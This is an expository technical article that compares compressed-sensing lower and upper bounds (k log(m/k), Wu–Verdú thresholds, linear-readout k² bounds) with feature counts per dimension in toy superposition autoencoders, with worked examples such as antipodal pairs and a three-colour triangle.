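# Compressed-sensing measurement bounds and the number of features toy neural networks store per dimension

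## Two ways to count how many features fit in a layer

Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics and signal processing about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of those numbers. A hundred measurements generally can't determine a thousand unknown numbers, but they can be enough if they are well chosen and only a handful of the unknowns are nonzero. The field's theorems give a number of measurements that suffices and a number below which every method fails.

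A similar problem arises inside neural networks. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the layer's number of hidden dimensions. If every property of the input needed its own dimension, a layer could hold no more properties than it has dimensions. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks suspect that layers hold more by letting properties share dimensions, which they call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely, and pointed to compressed sensing as closely related mathematics.

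We can work out how many features fit in a layer either by proving how many dimensions are needed to recover them, or by training a network and measuring how many features it keeps per dimension. Below, m is the number of features, d the number of hidden dimensions, k the number of features active at once, and p the probability that a given feature is active.

### Features, directions and interference

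In a real network, a feature might be the property that a text is in French or that an image contains a curve at some spot. In the toy setting, a feature is one entry of the input vector x, which the network has to store and reproduce. A feature is active when its entry is not zero, and the input is sparse when most entries are zero.

An encoder compresses the m feature values x₁, …, x_m into a hidden vector h with d entries. A linear encoder has a direction w_i, also a vector with d entries, for each feature i, and computes h = x₁w₁ + … + x_m w_m. A decoder estimates the feature values from h. The simplest decoder estimates x_i by the inner product of h with w_i.

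If all directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, this recovers every feature exactly. But d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than dimensions, some directions overlap, and the estimate of feature i then contains an extra term (w_i·w_j)x_j for every other active feature j whose direction overlaps with w_i. The error from these terms is called interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes positive interference, which inflates the estimate of a feature, from negative interference, which deflates it. The sign matters a great deal for small networks.

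*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate the problem. Three features, red, green and blue, are represented in a plane by arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees to each other. A dark red with red at 1/3 and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3, because the three arrows partly cancel. No decoder can tell the two apart. If the palette contains only colours with at most two of the three ingredients, the salmon is excluded and no two colours share a point. This sparsity makes the compression reversible, but only for colours in the palette.

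### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The version of Elhage and colleagues trains on synthetic data, so that the experimenter knows the true features. Each entry x_i of an input is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the other entries. The network computes

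h = Wx, x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a d × m matrix whose columns are the directions w_i. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The bias vector b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU. Output i is ReLU(|w_i|²x_i + interference + b_i).

The encoder and decoder use the same matrix ("tied weights"), so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. This is a real restriction. Garg and colleagues allow a feature to have different directions for storage and reading, and show that features can be read perfectly even when their storage directions overlap. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference.

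Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small on average over the inputs:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)².

The experimenter chooses the weight I_i, which is the importance of feature i. An error on a feature with importance 10 adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error on a feature with importance 1. The loss does not require the network to store every feature or to reproduce any particular input well.

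The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues also trained the same network without it. That linear network gives one dimension each to the d most important features and drops the others, however sparse the data are, so the benchmark is one feature per dimension.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has m = 2 and d = 1, so the hidden layer is a single number. One way to store both features is W = [1, −1], which gives h = x₁ − x₂. The two features point in opposite directions along one line and are called an antipodal pair. With zero bias, the first output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second is ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

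When both features are zero, h is zero and both outputs are correct. When only the first is active, say at 0.8, h is 0.8. The first output is then 0.8 and the second is ReLU(−0.8) = 0, so both are correct. The interference on the second feature is as large as it can be, but it is negative, so the ReLU removes it. By symmetry, both outputs are also correct when only the second feature is active.

When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. For x = (0.8, 0.5), the hidden number is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, each too low by 0.5. For x = (1, 1), the hidden number is 0, the same as for x = (0, 0), so here too no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

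Whether the antipodal pair is better than storing only one feature depends on how often the two features coincide, which happens with probability p². In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the two options for features that take only the values 0 and 1. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other has an expected squared error of p. The antipodal pair has an error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2. They note that a better decoder would output the average value for the dropped feature, which reduces the error to p(1 − p) and moves the crossover down to p = 1/3. At p = 0.05, the antipodal pair has an error of 0.005, compared with 0.0475 for storing one feature with the better decoder.

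In the same example, recovery depends heavily on the decoder. Shi and colleagues score each feature by R², the share of its variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. With the ReLU, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and closer to 1 for rarer features. The best linear decoder has an R² of 1/2 for every p because it cannot remove the interference on the inactive feature.

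In the colour triangle, the three directions are 120 degrees apart, and the toy decoder is exact when one feature is active because all the interference is negative. If red and green are both 1 and blue is 0, however, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The point in the plane still determines the colour, given that at most two ingredients are active. A decoder that searched for the right combination would find it, but a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU does not. Rescaling W does not help, because doubling the outputs corrects this input but makes the outputs wrong for inputs with one active colour.

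### A fixed number of active features, or a probability

Sparsity has two meanings in this literature, and much of the difficulty in comparing proofs with experiments comes from the slide between them.

In compressed sensing, a vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. The usual theorems give a uniform guarantee, meaning one that holds for every k-sparse vector. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) builds k-sparse vectors for its simulations by drawing 1,000 random entries, keeping the k largest and setting the rest to zero.

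The toy autoencoder doesn't limit how many features can be active at once. Each of its m features is active independently with probability p, so the number of active features varies between inputs, with an average of pm. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, train the same kind of network on 10,000 features with 50 active on average (p = 0.005). About seven in ten inputs then have between 43 and 57 active features. Much larger numbers are rare but possible, so the only k that covers every input is m itself, which rules out compression. Applying a theorem about k-sparse vectors therefore means replacing k with something like the average, pm, and accepting that some inputs exceed it.

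A decoder can handle far more active features on typical inputs than on worst-case ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the toy decoder for inputs of zeros and ones, requiring only that it identify the active features. When each feature is active at random, the decoder succeeds with a number of active features that grows almost in proportion to d. They guarantee success on every k-sparse input only for k up to about the square root of d.

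Elhage and colleagues connect the two descriptions by sorting the inputs according to how many features are active. With L_k for the loss summed over the patterns of exactly k active features, the expected loss is

L = (1 − p)^m L₀ + p(1 − p)^(m−1) L₁ + … + p^m L_m.

As p goes to zero with m held fixed, L₀ and L₁ dominate. These terms cover inputs with at most one active feature, where negative interference adds no loss. Whether they dominate depends on the product pm rather than p alone. With 5 features and p = 0.05, about 98 inputs in 100 have at most one active feature. With 10,000 features and p = 0.005, such inputs practically never occur, even though each feature is ten times rarer.

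Antipodal pairs avoid this. Suppose 2d features form d pairs, each on its own axis and perpendicular to all the others. Each feature then gets interference only from its partner, which is active with probability p no matter how many other features are active. A network can therefore behave as if its inputs had one active feature when they have dozens.

### What a proof bounds and what an experiment counts

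Garg and colleagues state the question in a form that suits both fields. Given m, k and an error tolerance ε, they ask for the smallest dimension d at which some encoder and decoder can recover every entry of every k-sparse vector of length m to within ε. The classical answer is about k log(m/k) if the decoder can be any procedure.

Lower bounds of this kind hold even under weak requirements. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves one for a fixed matrix that must work for all inputs, and another for a random matrix that need only work with probability 3/4 for each input. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain that unlimited computing power does not help the decoder, because the bound concerns the information in the measurements. For given m and k, a minimum d sets a maximum for m/d, the number of features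 per dimension.

An experiment runs in the opposite direction. The experimenter fixes m, d and p, trains the network, and counts the features it has kept. The loss is an average, so the result is a compromise: the network may drop features outright, and it may accept large errors on inputs that seldom occur. The count also needs a rule for what it means to keep a feature, and there are several:

- Elhage and colleagues add up the squared lengths |w_i|² of all the directions, on the ground that this is about 1 for a stored feature and about 0 for a dropped one.
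- Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio (Σ|w_i|²)² / Σ|w_i|⁴, which equals the number of stored features when their directions all have the same length and the others vanish.
- Shi and colleagues count the overlapping features that one decoder of a stated type can read to a stated accuracy.

Each rule's count, divided by d, is 2 for the antipodal pair when p is small, provided that the decoder in the last rule may use a ReLU. The rules can disagree in other cases, so a figure for features per dimension is hard to interpret without its counting rule. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias, and found another solution that appears when both features are important and often active. Both weights are then about 1/√2 with the same sign, so the network outputs the average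 of x₁ and x₂ for each feature. The squared lengths add up to 1, but the participation ratio is 2, even though the hidden number cannot separate the features.

A trained network that stores more features than a uniform guarantee allows doesn't contradict any theorem either. At p = 0.05, the antipodal pair stores two features in one dimension and gets one input in 400 wrong. Recovering every input accurately would take two dimensions. Recovering only inputs with a single active feature would also take two if that feature could be negative, as in most of compressed sensing, because −1 in the first feature and +1 in the second give the same h. In the triangle, the network does less than the proof allows. Two dimensions are enough to recover any two of three colours, but not with the toy decoder.

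The sources use different letters, and m is the easiest to misread because several of the main papers use it for the number of dimensions. Dashes mark sources that work only with a fixed k.

| Source | Features | Hidden dimensions | Active features | Activation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation used here | m | d | k (on average pm) | p |
| Elhage and colleagues | n | m | k | 1 − S |
| Shi and colleagues | d | m | k | p |
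| Guo and colleagues | n | m | Ē (an average) | p_i |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | n | d | k | p |
| Garg and colleagues | m | d | k | – |
| Do Ba and colleagues | n | m | k | – |

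## Proofs about exact and stable recovery: where k log(m/k) comes from

The classical estimate has a factor of k because the hidden vector has to encode k unknown values. The logarithm is harder to explain, because it is unnecessary with exact arithmetic and a decoder with unlimited computation.

### Exact recovery with perfect numbers

Suppose the hidden vector h = Wx contains no error and the decoder has unlimited computing time. The decoder cannot distinguish two k-sparse vectors x and y if Wx = Wy, which means that W maps x − y to zero. This difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so every k-sparse vector has a different hidden vector if every set of 2k columns of W is linearly independent.

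Some matrices with d = 2k rows have this property. If feature i has the direction (1, t_i, t_i², …), with 2k entries and a different number t_i for each feature, then any 2k of these directions are independent. Fewer rows can't work, because any 2k columns with fewer than 2k entries are dependent. Some nonzero combination of them gives zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse vectors with the same h. If entries may have either sign, exact recovery of every k-sparse vector therefore takes 2k dimensions, so four active features need 8 dimensions whether m is 400 or 400 million.

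Recovering a single typical input takes even fewer measurements. If one k-sparse vector is fixed and W is then drawn at random, k + 1 rows are enough. Any wrong set of k columns spans only k of the k + 1 dimensions, and h lies in that span with probability zero, so a decoder that searches for the sparsest vector that produces h finds the right one.

*Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) proves a version of this for random inputs. Each entry is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution, which covers the inputs of the toy autoencoder. As m grows with d/m fixed above p, a linear encoder with a suitable decoder recovers the whole vector with probability approaching one. With d/m fixed below p, the probability of failure approaches one for every linear encoder. Nonlinear encoders do no better if the decoder magnifies errors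 by at most a bounded factor. Recovery therefore takes about pm dimensions, which is 1/p features per dimension, or 20 at p = 0.05. Every feature counts as stored here because the decoder returns the entire vector.

For features that take only the values 0 and 1, the same theory puts the limit at zero. If feature i has weight 2^(−i), the binary digits of the single real number h list the active features, so a linear encoder with d = 1 can store any number of binary features, sparse or not.

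Feature 400 changes h by only 2^(−400), so even a tiny error in h destroys it. Continuous features are also fragile near their limit. Wu and Verdú bound the factor by which their decoder can amplify an error in h. For p = 0.05, this bound is about 29 at d = 0.2m, about 1,100 at d = 0.1m and about 4 × 10¹⁰ at d = 0.06m.

The logarithm already follows from this formula. Let d = c·pm, so c measures how far the layer exceeds the limit. Apart from the scaling of W, the magnification depends on p mainly through the factor (c/p)^(1/(c−1)). For fixed c, this factor grows without bound as features become rarer. It stays bounded if c grows in proportion to ln(1/p), and then d is proportional to pm ln(1/p), which is k ln(m/k) for k = pm.

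But the formula describes one construction, and Wu and Verdú think it is probably far from the best. A calculation with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a rigorous proof here, suggests that the mean squared error under very weak noise is only p/(d/m − p) times the noise variance. At d = 2pm this factor is 1 for every p. So stable recovery may not need the logarithm for typical inputs and vanishing noise. The proofs that the logarithm is necessary rely on worst-case errors, noise of a fixed size, or a limited number of bits.

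### Why k log(m/k) dimensions are enough

Searching through all sets of active features is slow because there are about a billion ways to choose 4 features out of 400. The standard alternative is ℓ1 minimisation, also known as basis pursuit. Among all vectors that W maps to h, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Standard linear programming software can solve this.

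In the colour triangle, ℓ1 minimisation recovers the input that the toy decoder got wrong, provided that no ingredient is allowed to be negative. The three directions add up to zero, so every combination (1 + t, 1 + t, t) gives the same hidden vector as red = green = 1. The constraint means t must be at least 0, and the sum is smallest at t = 0, which is the right answer. Without the constraint, ℓ1 minimisation would choose t = −1, which sets blue to −1.

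Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, give a condition on W under which the method works for every sparse vector and tolerates errors. For a sparsity level s, let δ_s be the smallest number such that

(1 − δ_s)|v|² ≤ |Wv|² ≤ (1 + δ_s)|v|² for every s-sparse vector v.

W has the restricted isometry property when δ_s is small, meaning that it nearly preserves the length of every s-sparse vector. Any s columns of W then behave almost like perpendicular vectors of length 1. The decoder receives h = Wx + e, where the error e has length at most η, and returns the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that W maps to within η of h. Candes and colleagues prove that if δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2, the distance between this vector and the true x is at most a constant times η, so recovery is exact when η = 0. The constant is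 about 8.8 when δ_4k = 1/5.

Their proof bounds the difference r between the decoder's answer and x. Both vectors fit the measurements to within η, so Wr has length at most 2η. The answer's sum of absolute values is no larger than that of x, so the absolute values of r's entries outside the k active positions sum to no more than those inside. This means r can't spread thinly over hundreds of inactive features, and most of its length must lie in the k active positions and the 3k largest entries elsewhere. W nearly preserves the length of such a 4k-sparse piece, so a short Wr implies a short r. No decoder could do much better, because even one given the active features in advance would make an error of about η.

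The logarithm comes from finding a matrix that has the property for every set of s columns at once. If the entries of W are drawn at random from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, the probability of a serious distortion for any one set falls exponentially with d, like e^(−cd) for some constant c. There are at most (em/s)^s sets, so the sum of their failure probabilities is small when cd exceeds s ln(em/s). Candès and colleagues quote the resulting condition as k ≤ C·d/log(m/d), which d of order k log(m/k) satisfies. Garg and colleagues state the noiseless result in the notation used here and credit it to Candès and Tao, to Candès, Romberg and Tao, and to Donoho.

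The condition is hard to meet in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions. Any 400 unit vectors in 30 dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least 370/(30 × 399), or 0.031. In a typical set of 16 columns, these overlaps make δ_16 at least 0.68. The theorem for k = 4 requires 3δ_16 to be below 2, so no 30 × 400 matrix qualifies. Such a matrix may still work well with ℓ1 minimisation, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

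The number of dimensions needed also depends on the decoder. A single network layer can't run an optimisation, and Garg and colleagues show that linear readout needs nearly k² dimensions instead of k.

### Why far fewer are not enough

Do Ba and colleagues prove the converse for decoders that handle inputs that are only approximately sparse. They require that, for every x, the sum of absolute errors is at most a constant a, such as 2, times the sum of the absolute values of all entries outside the k largest in magnitude. For a k-sparse input the second sum is zero, so recovery must be exact. For other inputs, the error may grow in proportion to that sum.

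Their argument for a fixed matrix counts how many well-separated regions fit into d dimensions.

1. Choose many sparse vectors that lie far apart. Cut the m entries into k blocks of m/k, and consider vectors with a single 1 in each block and 0 elsewhere. Such a vector is like a word of k letters from an alphabet of m/k letters. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory supplies a set Y of these vectors in which any two differ in at least k entries, and ln|Y| is at least (k/2) ln(m/4k).
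2. Surround each vector y in Y with a ball, consisting of all vectors y + z where the absolute values in z add up to at most rk. Here r = 1/(3 + 2a).
3. Suppose that W maps points from two different balls, y + z and y' + z', to the same hidden vector. The decoder then gives one answer for both. By the guarantee, the answer is within (1 + a)rk of y and also within (1 + a)rk of y', so y and y' are at most k(2 + 2a)/(3 + 2a) apart. This is less than k, which contradicts the choice of Y. The images of the balls therefore never overlap.
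4. Compare volumes. The images of the balls are shifted copies of one d-dimensional body. All of them fit inside the same body enlarged by the factor (1 + r)/r = 4 + 2a, whose volume is larger by the factor (4 + 2a)^d. So |Y| ≤ (4 + 2a)^d, and d is at least ln|Y|/ln(4 + 2a).

Steps 1 and 4 together imply that d is at least a constant times k log(m/k). The balls are necessary because, if the inputs were only the points in Y, the volumes in step 4 would be zero and W could pack the points arbitrarily close together.

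The constant in the packing bound is small, though. With a = 1, m = 400 features and k = 4, the bound requires only 4 dimensions, while exact recovery takes 2k = 8. The packing bound exceeds 2k only when m/k is above about 5,200. At the scale of toy networks, it has the right form for very sparse inputs but is too small to be of almost any numerical use.

### Random errors are easier than chosen ones

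Do Ba and colleagues also prove a bound for random matrices that are allowed to fail occasionally. They show that placing a random error in each ball, instead of the worst one, would not give this bound. When z is drawn uniformly from the ball, its total absolute value is spread over all m entries, so its Euclidean length is tiny compared with the distance between two members of Y. A random matrix then separates the members of Y with high probability using a number of rows proportional to k, with no logarithmic factor.

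Their randomised lower bound uses a communication game instead. Alice holds a long string of bits. Bob knows a position in the string and all the bits after it, and he must name the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know the position and can send Bob only one message. By a known theorem, that message must be about as long as her whole string for Bob to succeed two times out of three.

Alice cuts her string into log m chunks and uses each chunk to select a vector x_j from a set like Y. She forms x = Dx₁ + D²x₂ + D³x₃ + …, where D = 2a + 3, and sends Bob the rounded measurements Wx. Bob subtracts the terms he can work out from the bits he knows. The largest remaining term outweighs all the smaller ones together, so an approximately correct decoder lets him recover it, along with the bit he wants. The string contains about k log(m/k) · log m bits, and each measurement takes about log m bits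 to send, so d must be of order k log(m/k).

So the logarithm remains even if the matrix is random and recovery occasionally fails. But the hard inputs in this proof have values at log m different scales, and the largest scale is a power of m times the smallest. The toy autoencoder never receives such inputs, since its features lie between 0 and 1 and most are exactly zero.

The k log(m/k) bound also depends on the measurements being linear. Do Ba and colleagues point out that an encoder able to inspect x could store the k largest values and their positions in about 2k numbers. Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, describe an intermediate case in which each measurement can depend on earlier results, and the log(m/k) factor shrinks to log log(m/k). A layer that computes all its hidden numbers at once cannot adapt its measurements this way.

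Price and Woodruff also show how the constant depends on the accuracy required. If the length of the error may be up to 1 + ε times the best possible value, recovery needs about (1/ε) k log(m/k) measurements when they are fixed in advance. Tightening ε from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the number of measurements needed by about five.

### Noise of a fixed size

Noise in the measurements is a more familiar reason for the logarithm. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, considers h = Wx + e, where the entries of W and of the noise e are random normal with variance 1. The decoder only has to identify which k features are active.

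For the lower bound, Wainwright makes the problem easier by telling the decoder that every active feature has the same known value μ. There are then N possible answers, where N is the number of ways of choosing k features out of m. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, says that a decoder often errs if the observations carry much less information than ln N. How much they carry depends on how far apart the noiseless measurements for two different answers lie. On average, the squared distance is at most about 2μ²kd, because each of the d measurements contributes at most 2μ²k. Since ln N is at least k ln(m/k), reliable recovery needs

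d ≥ constant × k ln(m/k) / (μ²k).

The numerator is the information needed to identify the active features, and the denominator is the signal-to-noise ratio of one measurement. If μ² = 1/k, signal and noise are equally strong and the formula reduces to k ln(m/k). Stronger features lower the bound, but Wainwright's sufficient condition never falls below a constant times k ln(m/k). He expects that a better analysis could narrow the gap between the two conditions.

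His result applies to random normal matrices only, while a trained W is far from random. The counting idea behind it is more general.

### Counting bits

There are about 1.05 billion ways to choose 4 features out of 400, so specifying which 4 are active takes 30 bits. In general, specifying k active features out of m takes between k log₂(m/k) and k log₂(em/k) bits, or between 26.6 and 32.3 here. If each hidden dimension reliably conveys b bits, the layer needs at least 30/b dimensions to identify the active features, and more to convey their values.

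The logarithm therefore comes from having to identify which features are active. With unlimited precision, b is infinite and this requires no extra dimensions, since the binary digits of a single number can record which features are active. Noise makes b finite. Wu and Verdú use Shannon's formula, under which a measurement whose signal is S times as strong as normally distributed noise conveys at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits. If signal and noise are equally strong, each dimension carries at most half a bit, so identifying 4 active features out of 400 takes at least 60 dimensions. The minimum falls to 15 dimensions at S = 15 and about 6 at S = 1,000.

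These figures are lower limits for any encoder and any decoder. They don't guarantee that a linear encoder reaches them.

When each feature is active independently with probability p, the entropy takes the place of the count. The average information needed per feature is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.01, H(p) is 0.081 bits, so 400 features need 32 bits. That is slightly more than if exactly four features were active, because the number of active features is also unknown. The layer can hold at most b/H(p) features per dimension, or about 12 for every bit that a dimension conveys. The formula assumes that all features are equally likely to be active. If they are not, the entropy of each feature has to be calculated separately and added up.

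### From measurements to features per dimension

Suppose that recovery of a given kind needs d ≥ C·k ln(m/k), with some constant C. Replacing k by its average pm gives d ≥ C·pm ln(1/p), and therefore

m/d ≤ 1/(C p ln(1/p)).

The right-hand side doesn't contain d, so at a fixed activation probability, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features. The common statement that a layer can store exponentially many features, which Garg and colleagues also make, applies when k is fixed instead. Solving d = C·k ln(m/k) for m gives m = k·e^(d/(Ck)). With k = 4 and C = 1, 30 dimensions hold about 7,200 features and 60 dimensions hold about 13 million. But four active features out of 13 million means that p has dropped to about 3 in 10 million. The exponential growth comes from making each feature rarer as the layer gets wider. Whether wider layers in real networks hold rarer features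 is an empirical question.

The formula is useful only for small p. Above p = 0.37, the number of features it allows per dimension increases with p, which makes no sense.

The table sets C = 1 for illustration, but no theorem quoted above establishes that value. The explicit constant of Do Ba and colleagues is at most 0.28, so their bound rules out only counts at least 3.5 times as large as those for C = 1. At these probabilities, setting C = 1 amounts to assuming that each dimension conveys between 1.6 and 2.1 bits about which features are active.

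For ℓ1 minimisation with random matrices and no noise, a precise answer exists. Wu and Verdú give formulas for the ratio d/m above which it recovers a random sparse input with high probability as m grows. For features that can't be negative, the threshold is the minimum over α ≥ 0 of

p(1 + α²) + (1 − p)[(1 + α²)Φ(−α) − αφ(α)],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. For features of either sign, the square bracket counts twice. Evaluating these formulas gives the two ℓ1 columns below. All the columns count every one of the m features as stored.

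| Activation probability p | 1/(p ln(1/p)), i.e. C = 1 | ℓ1 decoder, features ≥ 0 | ℓ1 decoder, either sign | Noiseless limit 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 21.7 | 19 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 145 | 119 | 106 | 1,000 |

As p goes to zero, the ℓ1 threshold approaches 2p ln(1/p) in both cases, so the limiting constant for this decoder is 2. Convergence is very slow, and in the range of the table the effective constant is between 1.1 and 1.2 for non-negative features and between 1.3 and 1.5 for features of either sign. C = 1 is therefore a reasonable, if somewhat optimistic, rough guide to what ℓ1 minimisation achieves at the sparsities used in toy experiments.

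Other decoders might exceed the ℓ1 count. At p = 0.01, the noiseless limit is five times the ℓ1 count for non-negative features. *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011) uses specially structured matrices and an iterative decoder to try to reach that limit, so the gap may come more from ℓ1 minimisation and unstructured random matrices than from limited computing power. Shi and colleagues note in their survey that seemingly conflicting bounds often assume different decoders, feature values or permitted errors.

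### The number of active features varies

Replacing k with pm treats the number of active features as if it always equaled its average, which makes little difference in large systems. With 400,000 features and p = 0.01, an average of 4,000 are active, and only one input in a thousand has more than about 4,200. Using the larger number raises k ln(m/k) by about 4 percent. Wu and Verdú's theorem applies in the limit of large systems, where the share of active features converges to p.

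With 400 features and p = 0.01, an average of 4 features are active at once, but the 99.9th percentile is 11. The expression k ln(m/k) is 18 for 4 active features and 40 for 11. The formula for ℓ1 minimisation with non-negative features gives a similar range, from 21 dimensions to 44. A layer with 30 dimensions is near the middle of both ranges.

For C = 1, 30 dimensions are enough for up to 7 active features, and about one input in twenty has more. Whether 400 features "fit" depends on what happens to those inputs. With the same features and activation probability, a guarantee that covers 99.9 percent of inputs requires 40 dimensions (10 features per dimension), and one for the average input requires 18 (22 features per dimension). Calculations that allow a certain error on each input don't require choosing a single k.

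## Proofs about one-layer decoders: why a network layer may need more dimensions

ℓ1 minimisation, which achieves the k log(m/k) bound, solves an optimisation problem for every input. A neuron in the next layer of a network only takes one weighted sum of the entries of h, adds a bias and applies a fixed function such as the ReLU. No neuron can search through candidate answers, so a layer may need more dimensions to recover the same inputs.

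### The triangle, read by a single layer

In the colour triangle, the toy decoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0) for x = (1, 1, 0), while ℓ1 minimisation recovers x. A two-step decoder can also recover x if no feature is negative and at least one is zero. It computes y = (2/3)Wᵀh, which equals x minus the average of its entries, and then subtracts the smallest entry of y from all three. In the example, Wᵀh is (1/2, 1/2, −1) and y is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), so the result is (1, 1, 0).

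The last step needs the minimum of three numbers, which no neuron can find with one weighted sum. Other weights and biases don't help enough. Suppose a neuron estimates the first feature as ReLU(s), where s is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a bias, and that its error is at most e whenever at most two features are active. Because the three directions add up to zero, the hidden vectors of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) add up to the hidden vector of (1, 0, 0), and (0, 0, 0) has h = 0, so

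s(1, 1, 0) + s(1, 0, 1) = s(1, 0, 0) + s(0, 0, 0).

The left side must be at least 2(1 − e), and the right side can be at most (1 + e) + e, so e is at least 1/4. The toy weights with a bias of 1/4 reach this limit. They return (3/4, 3/4, 0) for the input (1, 1, 0), but they also return 1/4 for every feature when no feature is active.

When all three features are active, no decoder can reliably recover them. Shi and colleagues point out that (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both give h = 0. Every (t, t, t) with positive t also gives h = 0, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

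### Reading every feature with one matrix

Garg and colleagues study the price of one-layer decoding in general. The encoder stores feature i along a direction w_i, and the decoder reads it with a probe v_i, another vector with d entries. The estimate of feature i is

v_i·h = Σ_j (v_i·w_j) x_j.

They ask for the smallest d at which directions and probes can be chosen so that the probes estimate every feature to within ε, for every k-sparse x with entries between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues call this property linear accessibility. Elhage and colleagues had assumed that features stored along directions have it.

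The numbers v_i·w_j form an m × m matrix M. Reading every input perfectly would require M to be the identity matrix, which has rank m. But the vectors v_i and w_j have only d dimensions, so M has rank at most d. The question is how close a matrix of rank d can come to the identity.

Their construction uses nearly perpendicular directions and reads each feature along its own direction. Every entry of W is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, so every direction has length 1 and the overlap of two directions is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the overlap exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of directions, so some W keeps every overlap below μ once d exceeds (4/μ²) ln m. At most k features are active and each adds at most μ, so the interference stays below kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k gives

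d = (4k²/ε²) ln m.

One factor of k comes from allowing for k interfering features that all shift an estimate in the same direction, so each overlap must be below ε/k. The other arises because halving μ takes four times as many dimensions. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d.

### Why other directions and probes don't avoid the k²

A cleverer arrangement might conceivably avoid the k². A short averaging argument rules out most of the possible savings. It starts from a bound on average interference that Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove for any directions and any probes. They scale each probe to read exactly 1 when its own feature is at 1 and all others are at 0, so that the diagonal of M consists of ones. A matrix of rank d whose diagonal entries add up to m has squared entries that add up to at least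 m²/d. Without the diagonal, at least m(m − d)/d remains, spread over m(m − 1) entries, so the average squared overlap between a probe and another feature's direction is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

With many more features than dimensions this is close to 1/d, so typical overlaps are about 1/√d in size.

Some probe has at least this much interference on average. The worst input for it activates the k features with the largest overlaps and gives them the signs that make all the errors add up. If k² is at most m − 1, these k overlaps sum to at least k times the root mean square of all the probe's overlaps. The worst error is then about k/√d or more, and keeping it below ε requires

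m/d ≤ 1 + (m − 1)ε²/k².

With 400 features, 4 of them active, and an error below 1/2, a layer can hold at most 7.2 features per dimension, so it needs at least 56 dimensions. If a probe's output for its own feature can be slightly too low or too high, the lower bound is 44 dimensions.

The lower bound from this argument lacks a logarithmic factor, so it is far too low for very large m. Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). They use a theorem by Noga Alon: an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than η has rank at least a constant times ln n/(η² ln(1/η)). With η = ε/k, the theorem implies that if d is too small, M has an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k. But an error larger than ε requires about k such entries in the same row, and the proof finds them as follows.

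1. Take any group of r = m/(4k + 1) features and keep only the rows and columns of M that belong to them. If d is below the bound, Alon's theorem forces an entry larger than ε/k in this smaller matrix. Every group of r features therefore contains two that interfere.
2. Draw a graph with one point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Every group of r points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then implies that the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines.
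3. Each line stands for at least one large entry of M, so some row has at least m/(2r) − 1/2 of them, which is 2k.
4. At least k of these entries have the same sign. Set those k features to 1 and all others to 0. The probe of this row should read 0, but it reads more than ε.

With m = 400 and k = 4, each group has about 23 features and the proof finds a probe with eight large overlaps.

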